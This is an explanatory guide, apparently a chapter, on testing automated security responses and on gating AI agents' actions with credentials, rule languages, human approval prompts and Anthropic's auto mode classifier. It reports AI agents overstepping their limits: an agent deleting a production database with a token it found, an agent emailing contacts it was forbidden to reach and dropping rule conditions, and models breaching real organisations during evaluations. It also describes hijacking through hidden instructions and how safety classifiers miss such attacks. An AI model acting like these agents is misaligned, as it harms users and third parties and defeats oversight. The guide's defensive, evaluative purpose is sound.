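Judging each decision by its results would be better, but the company sees only the results of what it did. In the 1,000 replayed alerts, the template would have locked ten accounts that the analyst left open. The company may know whether a thief was using them, but not what work a lock would have interrupted. For the ten accounts that only the analyst locked, the company knows what the lock interrupted, but not what would have happened if they had stayed open.

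*AI as an intervention* recommends *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different way of deciding would have turned out. A common version is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]}{q(a_i \mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

In case $i$, $x_i$ is the information available, $a_i$ is what people did, $\pi(x_i)$ is what the template would do, and $y_i$ is the harm that followed. The term in square brackets keeps only the cases where the template would do what people did. $q$ is the probability that people took that action in such a case, so an action they rarely took gets more weight.

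Suppose analysts faced 100 similar logins and locked 20 of the accounts, while the template would lock all 100. The 20 locks caused 400 units of harm in total. Because analysts locked 20% of the accounts, each lock is weighted by 5 (1 / 0.2). The estimated harm from locking all 100 accounts is therefore 2,000 units, or 20 per login.

This works only if the analysts' choice of which accounts to lock didn't depend on anything missing from the data. If they searched the chat first and locked only the accounts of people who hadn't mentioned a trip, those locks did the least harm, so the estimate is too low. The method is also useless for actions the analysts never took. If no analyst has ever locked the clerk's account on payroll day, $q$ is zero and the records contain no evidence of how much harm that would do.

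### What to do with each disagreement

It is better to have a second expert judge each disagreement between the template and the analyst, because treating every one as the template's error would copy the analyst's mistakes into the template. The second expert should see the evidence the analyst had at the time and both decisions in random order, and should be able to answer "both acceptable" or "can't tell". It also makes sense to include some cases on which the template and the analyst agreed, because both may be wrong.

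| What the review finds | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The template lacked a fact the analyst used | A chat message about Lisbon | Add the fact to the template, or send such cases to the analyst |
| A rule is missing, wrong or in conflict with another | No rule covers outages | Correct the rule and replay all the earlier cases |
| The record doesn't match what the analyst saw | Someone entered the trip a week later | Correct the record and leave the rule alone |
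| The analyst made a mistake | They closed an alert about a real theft at the end of a shift | Keep the rule, correct the record and tell the analyst |
| Both decisions are acceptable | Locking an intern's account, or phoning the intern first | Count both as right |
| Experts disagree about the policy | Whether a login four years ago makes Portugal a familiar country | Have the policy's owner decide and write down the reason |
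| Nobody can tell | The logs no longer exist | Report the case separately, and send similar ones to the analyst |

Zha and colleagues attribute about 40% of their rules' remaining errors to cases where the right answer was ambiguous, so more work on the rules would not fix those errors.

Before correcting the analyst, the company needs evidence about the case itself, because a disagreement with the template doesn't show who was wrong. If the analyst learns to defer to the template, the two will agree more often without either improving. Some apparent mistakes, like the alert the analyst closed on payroll day, are based on knowledge that isn't in the log, so the engineer should ask the analyst why they made a decision before marking it as an error.

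## Rehearsing the response away from the live system

Even when the template locks an account that the analyst would also lock, the lock can have the wrong effects. Suppose a thief is using the payroll clerk's password on an ordinary day. The lock succeeds but leaves the thief's mail session open. It also makes the nightly supplier payments fail at 2 a.m., because an engineer set them up years ago to log in as the clerk.

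Replaying old decisions and running in shadow mode can't reveal either problem, because neither method locks anything. The engineer has to rehearse the response itself and can do so in several ways.

| Method | What is real | What is simulated | What it can reveal about the account lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The template and live data | The lock and its effects | The executor picks the wrong account |
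| Staging copy | The directory and mail software | Users, data and workload | The mail session survives the lock |
| Cyber range | Networked machines and their software | Attackers and ordinary users | The thief gets back in through another machine |
| Digital twin | Current data from the live system | How the system reacts | The payments depend on the clerk's account |
| Fault injection | The executor's reaction to a fault | The cause of the fault | The executor closes the alert while the mail server is down |

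### Dry runs

In a dry run, the executor goes through the whole response but sends the final commands to a stand-in, which returns an invented reply. That reply is the dry run's weak point. If it is always "success", the engineer never sees what the template does when an account fails to lock. The next step may also check the real directory and find the account still open, which wouldn't happen in a live run.

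In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) used a stand-in of this kind to test an agent that emailed clients of a fictional asset manager. The email tool wrote each message to a log and returned "success". Every address ended in ".invalid", a domain that cannot receive mail, so a fault in the tool could not have sent anything to a real person.

In all 15 runs, the agent searched for people it wasn't allowed to contact when a simulated manager pressed for more recipients. It emailed such people in only a few runs (the paper gives both two and four). A dry run that logged only the emails would have missed the problem in most runs, so the engineer should record what the executor looks up as well as what it tries to change.

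*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a security agent that starts every response as a dry run and carries it out for real only when set conditions are met. Roy and Singh tested only the agent's reasoning, on a synthetic network of 50 nodes, so their results don't show how much harm the dry runs would prevent.

### Staging copies and digital twins

A staging copy is a second installation of the live software. The engineer logs in there as a test user, opens the mailbox, runs the template and tries to read another message. If the message opens, the lock would not shut out a thief who had already logged in.

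To find the payment problem, the engineer must also test things that should keep working. *COHORT* (2026) describes a system that tests fixes on an emulated network, which runs real device software on virtual machines. After applying a fix, the system repeats the attack and then checks whether the network's connections still work. It leaves earlier fixes in place when it tests a new one, because two fixes that are harmless separately may interfere with each other. For example, one playbook might move the supplier payments to a deputy's account, and another might then lock that account.

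But the staging copy may not include the payment job. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) describes a *digital twin* as a virtual representation linked to a real asset or process. A twin that reads the live job schedule could show that the payments use the clerk's account, but it would miss a payment script that somebody runs outside the schedule. A twin also only predicts how the live system will react, so an error in its model can hide an error in the template.

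### Security tools in a cyber range

A cyber range is an isolated network in which researchers or trainers stage attacks. Bridges, Rice and colleagues used one for the first hands-on study of SOAR tools, *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2023). They simulated a small company's network with about 50 virtual machines, including the usual security software and ticketing system. The makers of six commercial tools then had 13 working days to prepare and install them.

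The 24 participants were 21 US Navy staff and three people from the researchers' own laboratory. They followed written SOPs and spent over 200 hours investigating staged incidents, with and without the tools. A script recorded which window was active each second. The researchers also marked the tickets (the written records of the investigations) against a model answer.

Four of the six tools clearly shortened investigations, and the other two made no clear difference. Sorting a suspicious file took about 15 minutes by hand and almost no time with a tool. But the tickets were less accurate and complete with each of the six tools than without one. The same tool might fill in a field for one investigation and leave it blank for the next. These flaws matter to anyone who later audits the responses or uses the tickets to write new templates.

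Participants' opinions did not predict performance well. The tool they liked best produced poor tickets and was average for speed, while the fastest tool got middling ratings. The researchers had rated each tool's playbooks at installation, and participants tended to work less efficiently with the higher-rated tools. With only six tools, that could be chance, but it is a reason to run a playbook before trusting it. Several participants pointed out that the tools might have done better with more set-up time.

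The study measured investigations and their records, but not the disruption a response causes. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, included disruption in the score. Their range had 37 virtual machines, simulated staff doing ordinary work, and software that attacked the network for two hours. A defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, and each action carried a penalty.

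The researchers compared a hand-written rule, agents trained by trial and error in a simulator, and five people with experience of reading logs. The rule blocked the attack but had a high total cost because it acted on every alert. One of the trained agents also stopped the attack, with a consistently lower total cost than the rule. The people had the lowest cost and handled false alarms better than any agent.

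Without simulated staff, the range would probably have produced fewer false alarms, and the rule would have looked better than it was. Nyberg and colleagues describe an earlier test with four hosts and the attacker as the only user. An account-lock template tested there could lock everybody out without affecting its score.

### Breaking something on purpose

Disconnecting a test copy of the workflow engine from the travel system shows how the engine handles a missing answer. This test is a simple form of fault injection. Netflix popularized the method in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random.

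Bridges and colleagues cut the range's internet connection and then started each tool's playbook for investigating malware.

| What happened without the internet | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Completed the ticket and warned about failed queries | 1 |
| Stalled and displayed an error | 2 |
| Stalled without displaying an error | 1 |
| Finished with an incorrect result | 1 |
| Could not start | 1 |

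The tool that finished with an incorrect result is the most worrying, because nobody would have a reason to check it. In a second test, the researchers cut a tool's network access, introduced malware and then restored access. Five of the six tools recovered the events they had missed.

To test the account-lock template, the engineer could stop the mail server in the staging copy just after the template locks the account, then check that it notifies the analyst. The engineer's first draft of the template would close the alert, because its only action, the lock, had succeeded.

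### Recording the approval and the result separately

A fault can also occur between the analyst's approval and the end of the response. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system for educational networks that handles such faults. A rule engine sets each alert's severity and chooses the playbook. A small language model on the same computer writes advice for the administrator but can't change either choice. Another component carries out the response, either as a dry run or by adding temporary firewall rules.

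Huynh and colleagues checked the rule engine with 30 boundary cases. If a rule applies from five failed logins, for example, boundary tests use four, five and six, because a programmer can easily write "more than five" instead of "five or more". All 30 results matched the intended decisions. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the thresholds suit a real network.

The system stores the administrator's decision and the technical result in separate fields because an approved action can still fail.

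| Analyst's decision | Technical result | What a single field would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Not attempted | Not locked |
| Approved | Failed | Not locked |
| Approved | Succeeded | Locked |

In the first row, the analyst judged the login harmless. In the second, an intruder may still be in the account, so somebody needs to act. The account lock also needs a third field to record its effect on open sessions.

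If the system restarts during a response, it checks for the expected firewall rule. If the rule is there, it marks the response complete without running it again. Otherwise, it holds the case for a person, since a second attempt might create a duplicate rule. Both behaviours worked when tested, but the researchers tried only two interruptions. The same precaution would matter even more for refunds, where a repeated command could pay the customer twice.

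The language model added little. Rules and fixed reference notes met all the automatic criteria in 30 of 30 observations. With the model, 18 of 30 observations met them, the system had to correct the output every time, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer. The model was very small, so a larger one might do better. All the alerts were simulated, and everything ran on a single computer.

### What the copy lacks

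A response that works in a staging copy can still fail on the live system because the two differ in ways that are easy to overlook.

- **Permissions:** The engineer runs the test as an administrator, but the live executor can lock accounts and can't close sessions.
- **Load:** The mail server closes 20 test sessions in a second, but takes much longer on a busy morning with thousands of users.
- **Timing:** The copy has one directory server. The live system has several, and the thief can log in again through one that hasn't yet received the lock.
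- **Dependencies:** Nobody copied the supplier payments.

Few researchers have measured how much such differences matter. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator Nyberg and colleagues used to train their agents, notes that there is little precedent for comparing a simulator's predictions with an emulated network. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which success rates fell as low as 66% when automated defenders moved from simulation to emulation. Success rates could fall further on a live network, which has real staff and attackers.

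*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) points out that a more faithful network isn't enough if the task is badly modelled. For example, a range could reproduce the company's machines exactly but not penalise the executor for stopping the payments. *ARENA* (2026) proposes changing the attacker, target network, agent and checks one at a time, so that researchers can tell which change caused a failure.

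The test data can also change the result. Voroshilov's agent was supposed to email only clients who met three conditions, including investor status and consent to marketing. With one set of invented records, it dropped the investor condition from its searches but kept the consent condition. With another set, in which few people had given consent, it dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs. An agent may therefore follow a rule when a company tests it on tidy sample records but break that rule on the company's real records.

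Less realistic tests may make agents look safer than they are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently reported more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that tested similar risks. The benchmarks may differ in other ways, so realism might not explain the whole gap.

### Tools and users played by software

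Building a copy takes work, so developers often simulate the executor's tools instead. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with 50 recorded interactions from Lark, a workplace app. The baseline simulator gave generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. That would be a problem for an account-lock template that should retry when the directory is busy but alert the analyst when it denies permission. Simulated tools written as code came much closer to the real replies.

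A language model can also simulate tools by generating their responses. In *Gecko* (2026), another model judged whether an agent had completed its tasks. The judging model recognised 96.7% of successes when the agent used real tools and 91.3% when it used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures whether the tools were real or simulated.

Simulated people are harder to get right. Suppose that before locking an employee's account, the executor messages them to ask whether they are travelling. A language model playing the employee might reply at once with dates, a flight number and the client's name, while a real employee might take four hours to reply and write only "yes why".

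*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, were more polite and complained less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

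Telling a model how real customers behave didn't solve the problem. In a small trial, this made some features more realistic but lowered the model's overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The benchmark's automatic check was also unreliable. The people playing the customers considered 33% of the conversations it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then compared simulated customers with people in the United States on tasks of varying difficulty.

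| Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

So the simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some moderate ones. Part of both gaps may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A template that questions employees before a lock might similarly lock some groups out more often than others.

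Both studies used role-play in customer service, so the figures may not apply to security work. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

### When a rehearsal reaches real systems

A badly isolated rehearsal can harm outsiders. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, also under evaluation, broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

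*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends strictly isolating files, network connections and credentials before giving an agent real tools. *AI Sandboxes* warns that combining test environments can open a new path for commands or data to cross the boundary. The engineer therefore has to check the finished environment, even if each part was safe on its own. Before the executor runs, a person should check from inside the environment that its files, network connections and credentials are isolated.

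1. **Network:** Attempts to reach the live directory, the live mail system and outside addresses all fail.
2. **Credentials:** The live systems refuse every password and key in the test environment.
3. **Data and files:** The environment contains no real customers' addresses and no shared folders that lead back to the company.
4. **Stand-ins:** Each simulated tool returns the right error for a request that ought to fail, and sends nothing out.
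5. **Control:** Someone outside the environment can stop the test, and the executor can't alter the log.

Complete isolation makes some tests less realistic. The investigations in Bridges and colleagues' range relied on outside services such as VirusTotal, which checks suspicious files, and most of the tools failed without the internet. An engineer can record the services' results in advance and supply them from inside the range. This gives the executor the information it needs without internet access, but the recorded results gradually go out of date.

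## Approving or blocking each action as it comes

A rehearsal can only cover cases someone thought to rehearse, so the live executor needs a last check, called a *gate*, between deciding to lock an account and locking it. The gate allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. It can err by stopping a harmless action (a *false block*) or by letting a harmful one through (a *miss*).

The gate that approves or blocks each action may be a set of fixed rules, a person, or a language model that follows an approval template. A wrong block usually just delays a coding agent, but it is more serious when it stops a stolen email account from being locked, because the thief can keep reading the mail.

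### A written prohibition and an enforced one

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task and, without asking, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

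When Crane asked the agent to explain, it quoted instructions never to guess and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. Gizmodo describes these as "apparently" the agent's instructions, since they come from its own output. The rule on destructive commands covers only git, the system developers use to track changes to code. A person would realise that a ban on destroying code history extends to destroying the database, but the wording doesn't include it.

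Nothing enforced the instruction. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that it gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but he concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. A Railway employee described the same gap in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April.

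Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

| Protection | Depends on the agent's judgement? | Effect on a mistaken deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction never to run destructive commands | Yes | None if the agent ignores it |
| Token limited to one project | No | Other projects are out of reach |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | No | The owner can undo it |

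The narrower tokens might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab describes Railway's workspace and project tokens as limiting where a token works rather than what it can do there, so a token for changing one project's domains might still have been able to delete that project's data.

An engineer can make the account lock safer by giving the executor a credential that only allows it to lock personal accounts and close their sessions. The directory will then reject any attempt to lock an account it lists as a service account, even if the agent has misread its instructions. However, a credential can't easily make an exception for the payroll clerk one day a month.

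Many written security rules have no such control to enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public copies of CLAUDE.md, the file in which developers write instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A language model identified 870 security rules in these files. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. A developer can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" with a setting that blocks the command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none can inspect the contents of a commit.

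Yan counted only controls that need no programming, so a team that writes code could enforce more of these rules. The extraction method also found only about two-thirds of the eligible rules. But a developer can't tell from the files which rules are enforced. In the account-lock skill, a permission can enforce "Never lock a service account", but the team relies on the agent to "consider what the lock would stop today".

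### Rules that run before the action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for enforcing rules while an agent works. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. In this format, the rule for service accounts might be:

```
rule @inspect_service_lock
trigger LockAccount
check is_service_account
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Just before the agent locks an account, the software pauses the agent and checks whether the account is a service account. If it is, the analyst has to approve the lock. A rule is $r = (\eta_r, P_r, E_r)$, where $\eta_r$ is the triggering event, $P_r$ is a set of conditions and $E_r$ is a sequence of enforcement steps. The rule takes effect if the event occurs and every condition in $P_r$ is true. The conditions can refer to the trace so far, so a rule can also depend on whether the agent has searched the chat.

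AgentSpec has four kinds of enforcement.

| Enforcement | What happens | Possible use in the account lock |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent's task ends | It tries to delete an account |
| User inspection | A person allows or stops the action | It tries to lock a service account |
| Predefined action | The software carries out a set step | It hasn't searched the chat, so the software runs the search |
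| Self-examination | The model learns which rule it broke and plans again | It hasn't recorded a reason for the lock |

Self-examination is the weakest of these because it hands the decision back to the model.

The rule is short because most of its logic is in `is_service_account`, a function that a programmer has to write. If that function checks only labels, it will miss an unlabelled service account, as the simplified access policy did.

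Wang and colleagues tested the language on code, household robots and self-driving cars. For code, they gave an agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. In 58 of the other 89, the agent hadn't produced the flaw the instruction asked for, so there was nothing to flag. Excluding those 58 cases, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%.

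But flagging a program only sent it for inspection. The researchers acted as the user, examined each program closely and approved 58 of the 333 as harmless, though a busy developer might approve many more.

The rules stopped the household robot from completing any hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, it had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, it completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. One rule, against pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios. In the driving tests, the cars obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. These results show that the language can express useful rules, but the researchers wrote the rules using the benchmarks' risk descriptions. A security team would have to anticipate the risks itself.

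Checking a rule took under 3 milliseconds, while a coding task took 25 seconds on average, so the added delay is no reason to avoid such rules.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, a model since replaced, write rules from descriptions and a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of risky code but prevented only five of the eight driving offences. Some rules were too narrow, such as one meant to protect configuration files that covered only the files in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring, even to water a plant. A model writing rules for account locks is likely to make the same two mistakes. Its rules might protect only the service accounts the engineer mentioned, or require approval for every lock.

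When several rules apply, the gate needs an order of priority. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a gate in which "block" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". That order would settle the contradiction between the engineer's first two rules. In the same system, a model's approval becomes "ask" if its score is below 0.55. *Metis* (2026) puts the agent's current mode ahead of ordinary rules, so an old permission can't authorise a change while the agent is only supposed to be planning.

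### How people handle approval prompts

Official guidance relies heavily on human approval for high-impact actions. The most detailed recent figures on how well such approval works come from Anthropic, which sells an alternative.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

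Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, though they may do so because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger. Still, a plan describes what the agent intends to do, and a person sees far fewer plans than commands. The analyst could similarly approve a whole response (lock the account, close its sessions, phone the owner) instead of answering three prompts. The gate would then have to check that the executor kept to the approved response.

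Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Independent evidence suggests that repeated warnings lose their effect. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Brock Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention better.

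People can also trust a machine too much even when they are paying attention, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was very reliable but sometimes wrong. People using it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. An analyst who gets the prompt "Stolen account: approve lock?" may likewise accept the executor's conclusion without looking at the evidence.

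### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic tested human approval directly by planting dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

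Anthropic also gave the commands to *auto mode*, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Some figures below are calculated from Anthropic's by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have added little, because the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

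The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the commands planted early on but about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when to plant the commands, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

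The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but there are several reasons not to apply it directly to other work. Anthropic designed the study and has a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, and each saw only one planted command. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for these sessions, which matters because a gate that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

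The commands were also obviously dangerous, so a tester could recognise the danger just by reading them. Locking the payroll clerk's account, however, looks like any other lock, and the analyst recognises the danger because they know who releases the salaries. A classifier without that information would probably allow the lock. The study is better evidence against making people approve a stream of routine commands than against asking an analyst about a few unusual locks.

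### A template for the approver

Auto mode is a template for a decision that people used to make. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It is mainly meant to stop an agent that goes further than the user wanted while trying to help, for example by searching for other credentials when its own don't work. It also covers honest mistakes and attacks that hide instructions in a web page or file.

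Fixed rules first settle the simplest cases, such as reading a file. If a user has granted a permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, auto mode suspends it. Riskier actions go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that the user had already agreed, or the results of tool calls, which could contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. Leaving out the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

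Because of this choice, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed. For an account lock, the classifier's input would show that the agent had searched the chat, but it wouldn't include the message about Lisbon. A security team that copied the design would need another way to supply such facts, perhaps a separate program that reports "yes", "no" or "unclear".

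Most of the classifier's prompt is the same for every user. It instructs the classifier to work out what an action really does, which includes judging a chain of commands as one action and checking the contents of a script before allowing it to run. It also explains how to recognise consent. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

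Organisations can edit three slots in the middle of the prompt.

| Slot | Default in Claude Code | Possible entry for the account lock |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: what to trust | Only the code repository in use | The company's directory and mail system |
| Block rules: what to stop | More than 20 rules, such as those against mass deletion or turning off logs | Locking the only person who can release today's salaries |
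| Exceptions: what to allow anyway | A short list, such as installing software the project already declares | Locking an account whose owner has just reported a theft |

The prompt also has the classifier compare the action with the block rules first, then with the exceptions, and then consider what the user asked for. Suppose the payroll clerk phones on payroll day to report a stolen password. The block rule applies, but so does the exception, so the gate lets the agent lock the account. This is right only if the company would rather pay salaries late than risk a thief redirecting them, and whoever fills in the slots has to decide that.

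The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the action should be blocked, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it answers "no", the action goes ahead. If it answers "yes", the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

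After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user is brought in, or the program ends if no user is present. The account-lock executor could also have a safer alternative, such as closing the account's sessions and requiring the owner to log in again with a second form of identification.

### How often auto mode is wrong

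Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, real overstepping | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

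The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

With only 52 actions, the 17% is imprecise. It corresponds to about nine misses, so $\hat{p} = 9/52$ and $n = 52$. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of plausible miss rates:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

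For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96 and the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Even this interval assumes the 52 actions are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude any action that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used them to tune the first stage, so the results may look better than they would on new cases.

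Even if auto mode wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten harmful ones. Auto mode would block about 40 of the harmless actions and eight of the harmful ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. A coding agent can recover from a mistaken block by trying another route, but each mistaken block of an executor that locks accounts might leave some thieves with access.

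In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent to a drastic act. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrote the project's shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but hasn't found a version that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

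An analyst who writes "deal with that alert" is ambiguous in the same way, because they may want the executor to investigate or to lock the account. Rewording the template might help a little, but an enforced rule would be more reliable. The gate could require a recorded approval that names the action and the account and expires after ten minutes. A general instruction would then never count as approval, and neither would an approval given yesterday for a different account.

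Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published in April 2026. Auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) across 128 operations requests written to leave the scope or risk unclear, a much harder mix than everyday traffic.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at a user's request. To take such an action, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

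Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use, though the evidence is less clear. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

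In a further test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each agent with hidden instructions. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The value of a gate is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose automatic reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

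Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Dividing the work between gates

These gates fail in different ways, so the engineer can use each where it is strongest.

| What the executor tries to do | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an account | Credential | The directory refuses |
| Lock a service account | Fixed rule | The analyst decides |
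| Lock the only person who can release salaries today | Fixed rule, using payroll data | The analyst decides |
| Lock an account when a chat message might explain the trip | Classifier | It allows the lock or asks the analyst |
| Lock any other account that meets the conditions | Fixed rule | The lock goes ahead |

Sending every doubtful case to a person can use up the attention that human approval depends on. Suppose a company used auto mode's two stages and had someone review each action that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. For every 10,000 harmless actions and ten harmful ones, that person would see about 810 harmless actions and one harmful one. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would approve the harmful one about six times in seven. An expert who knows the company might do much better, but probably not after reviewing hundreds of prompts.

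When the gate does require approval, the analyst needs the facts that bear on the decision. A prompt that reads only "Lock account 4471?" invites a reflexive answer. A more useful prompt would show that the account belongs to the only clerk who can release today's salaries, that the device is new, and that a colleague mentioned Lisbon in the chat at 8:40. These facts should come before the executor's recommendation so that the analyst can form a view first.

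The facts may also change while the analyst is deciding. If the request arrives at 8:55 and the analyst approves it at 9:40, the employee may have entered their trip in the meantime. The gate should check the conditions again just before the lock and return the case to the analyst if any have changed.

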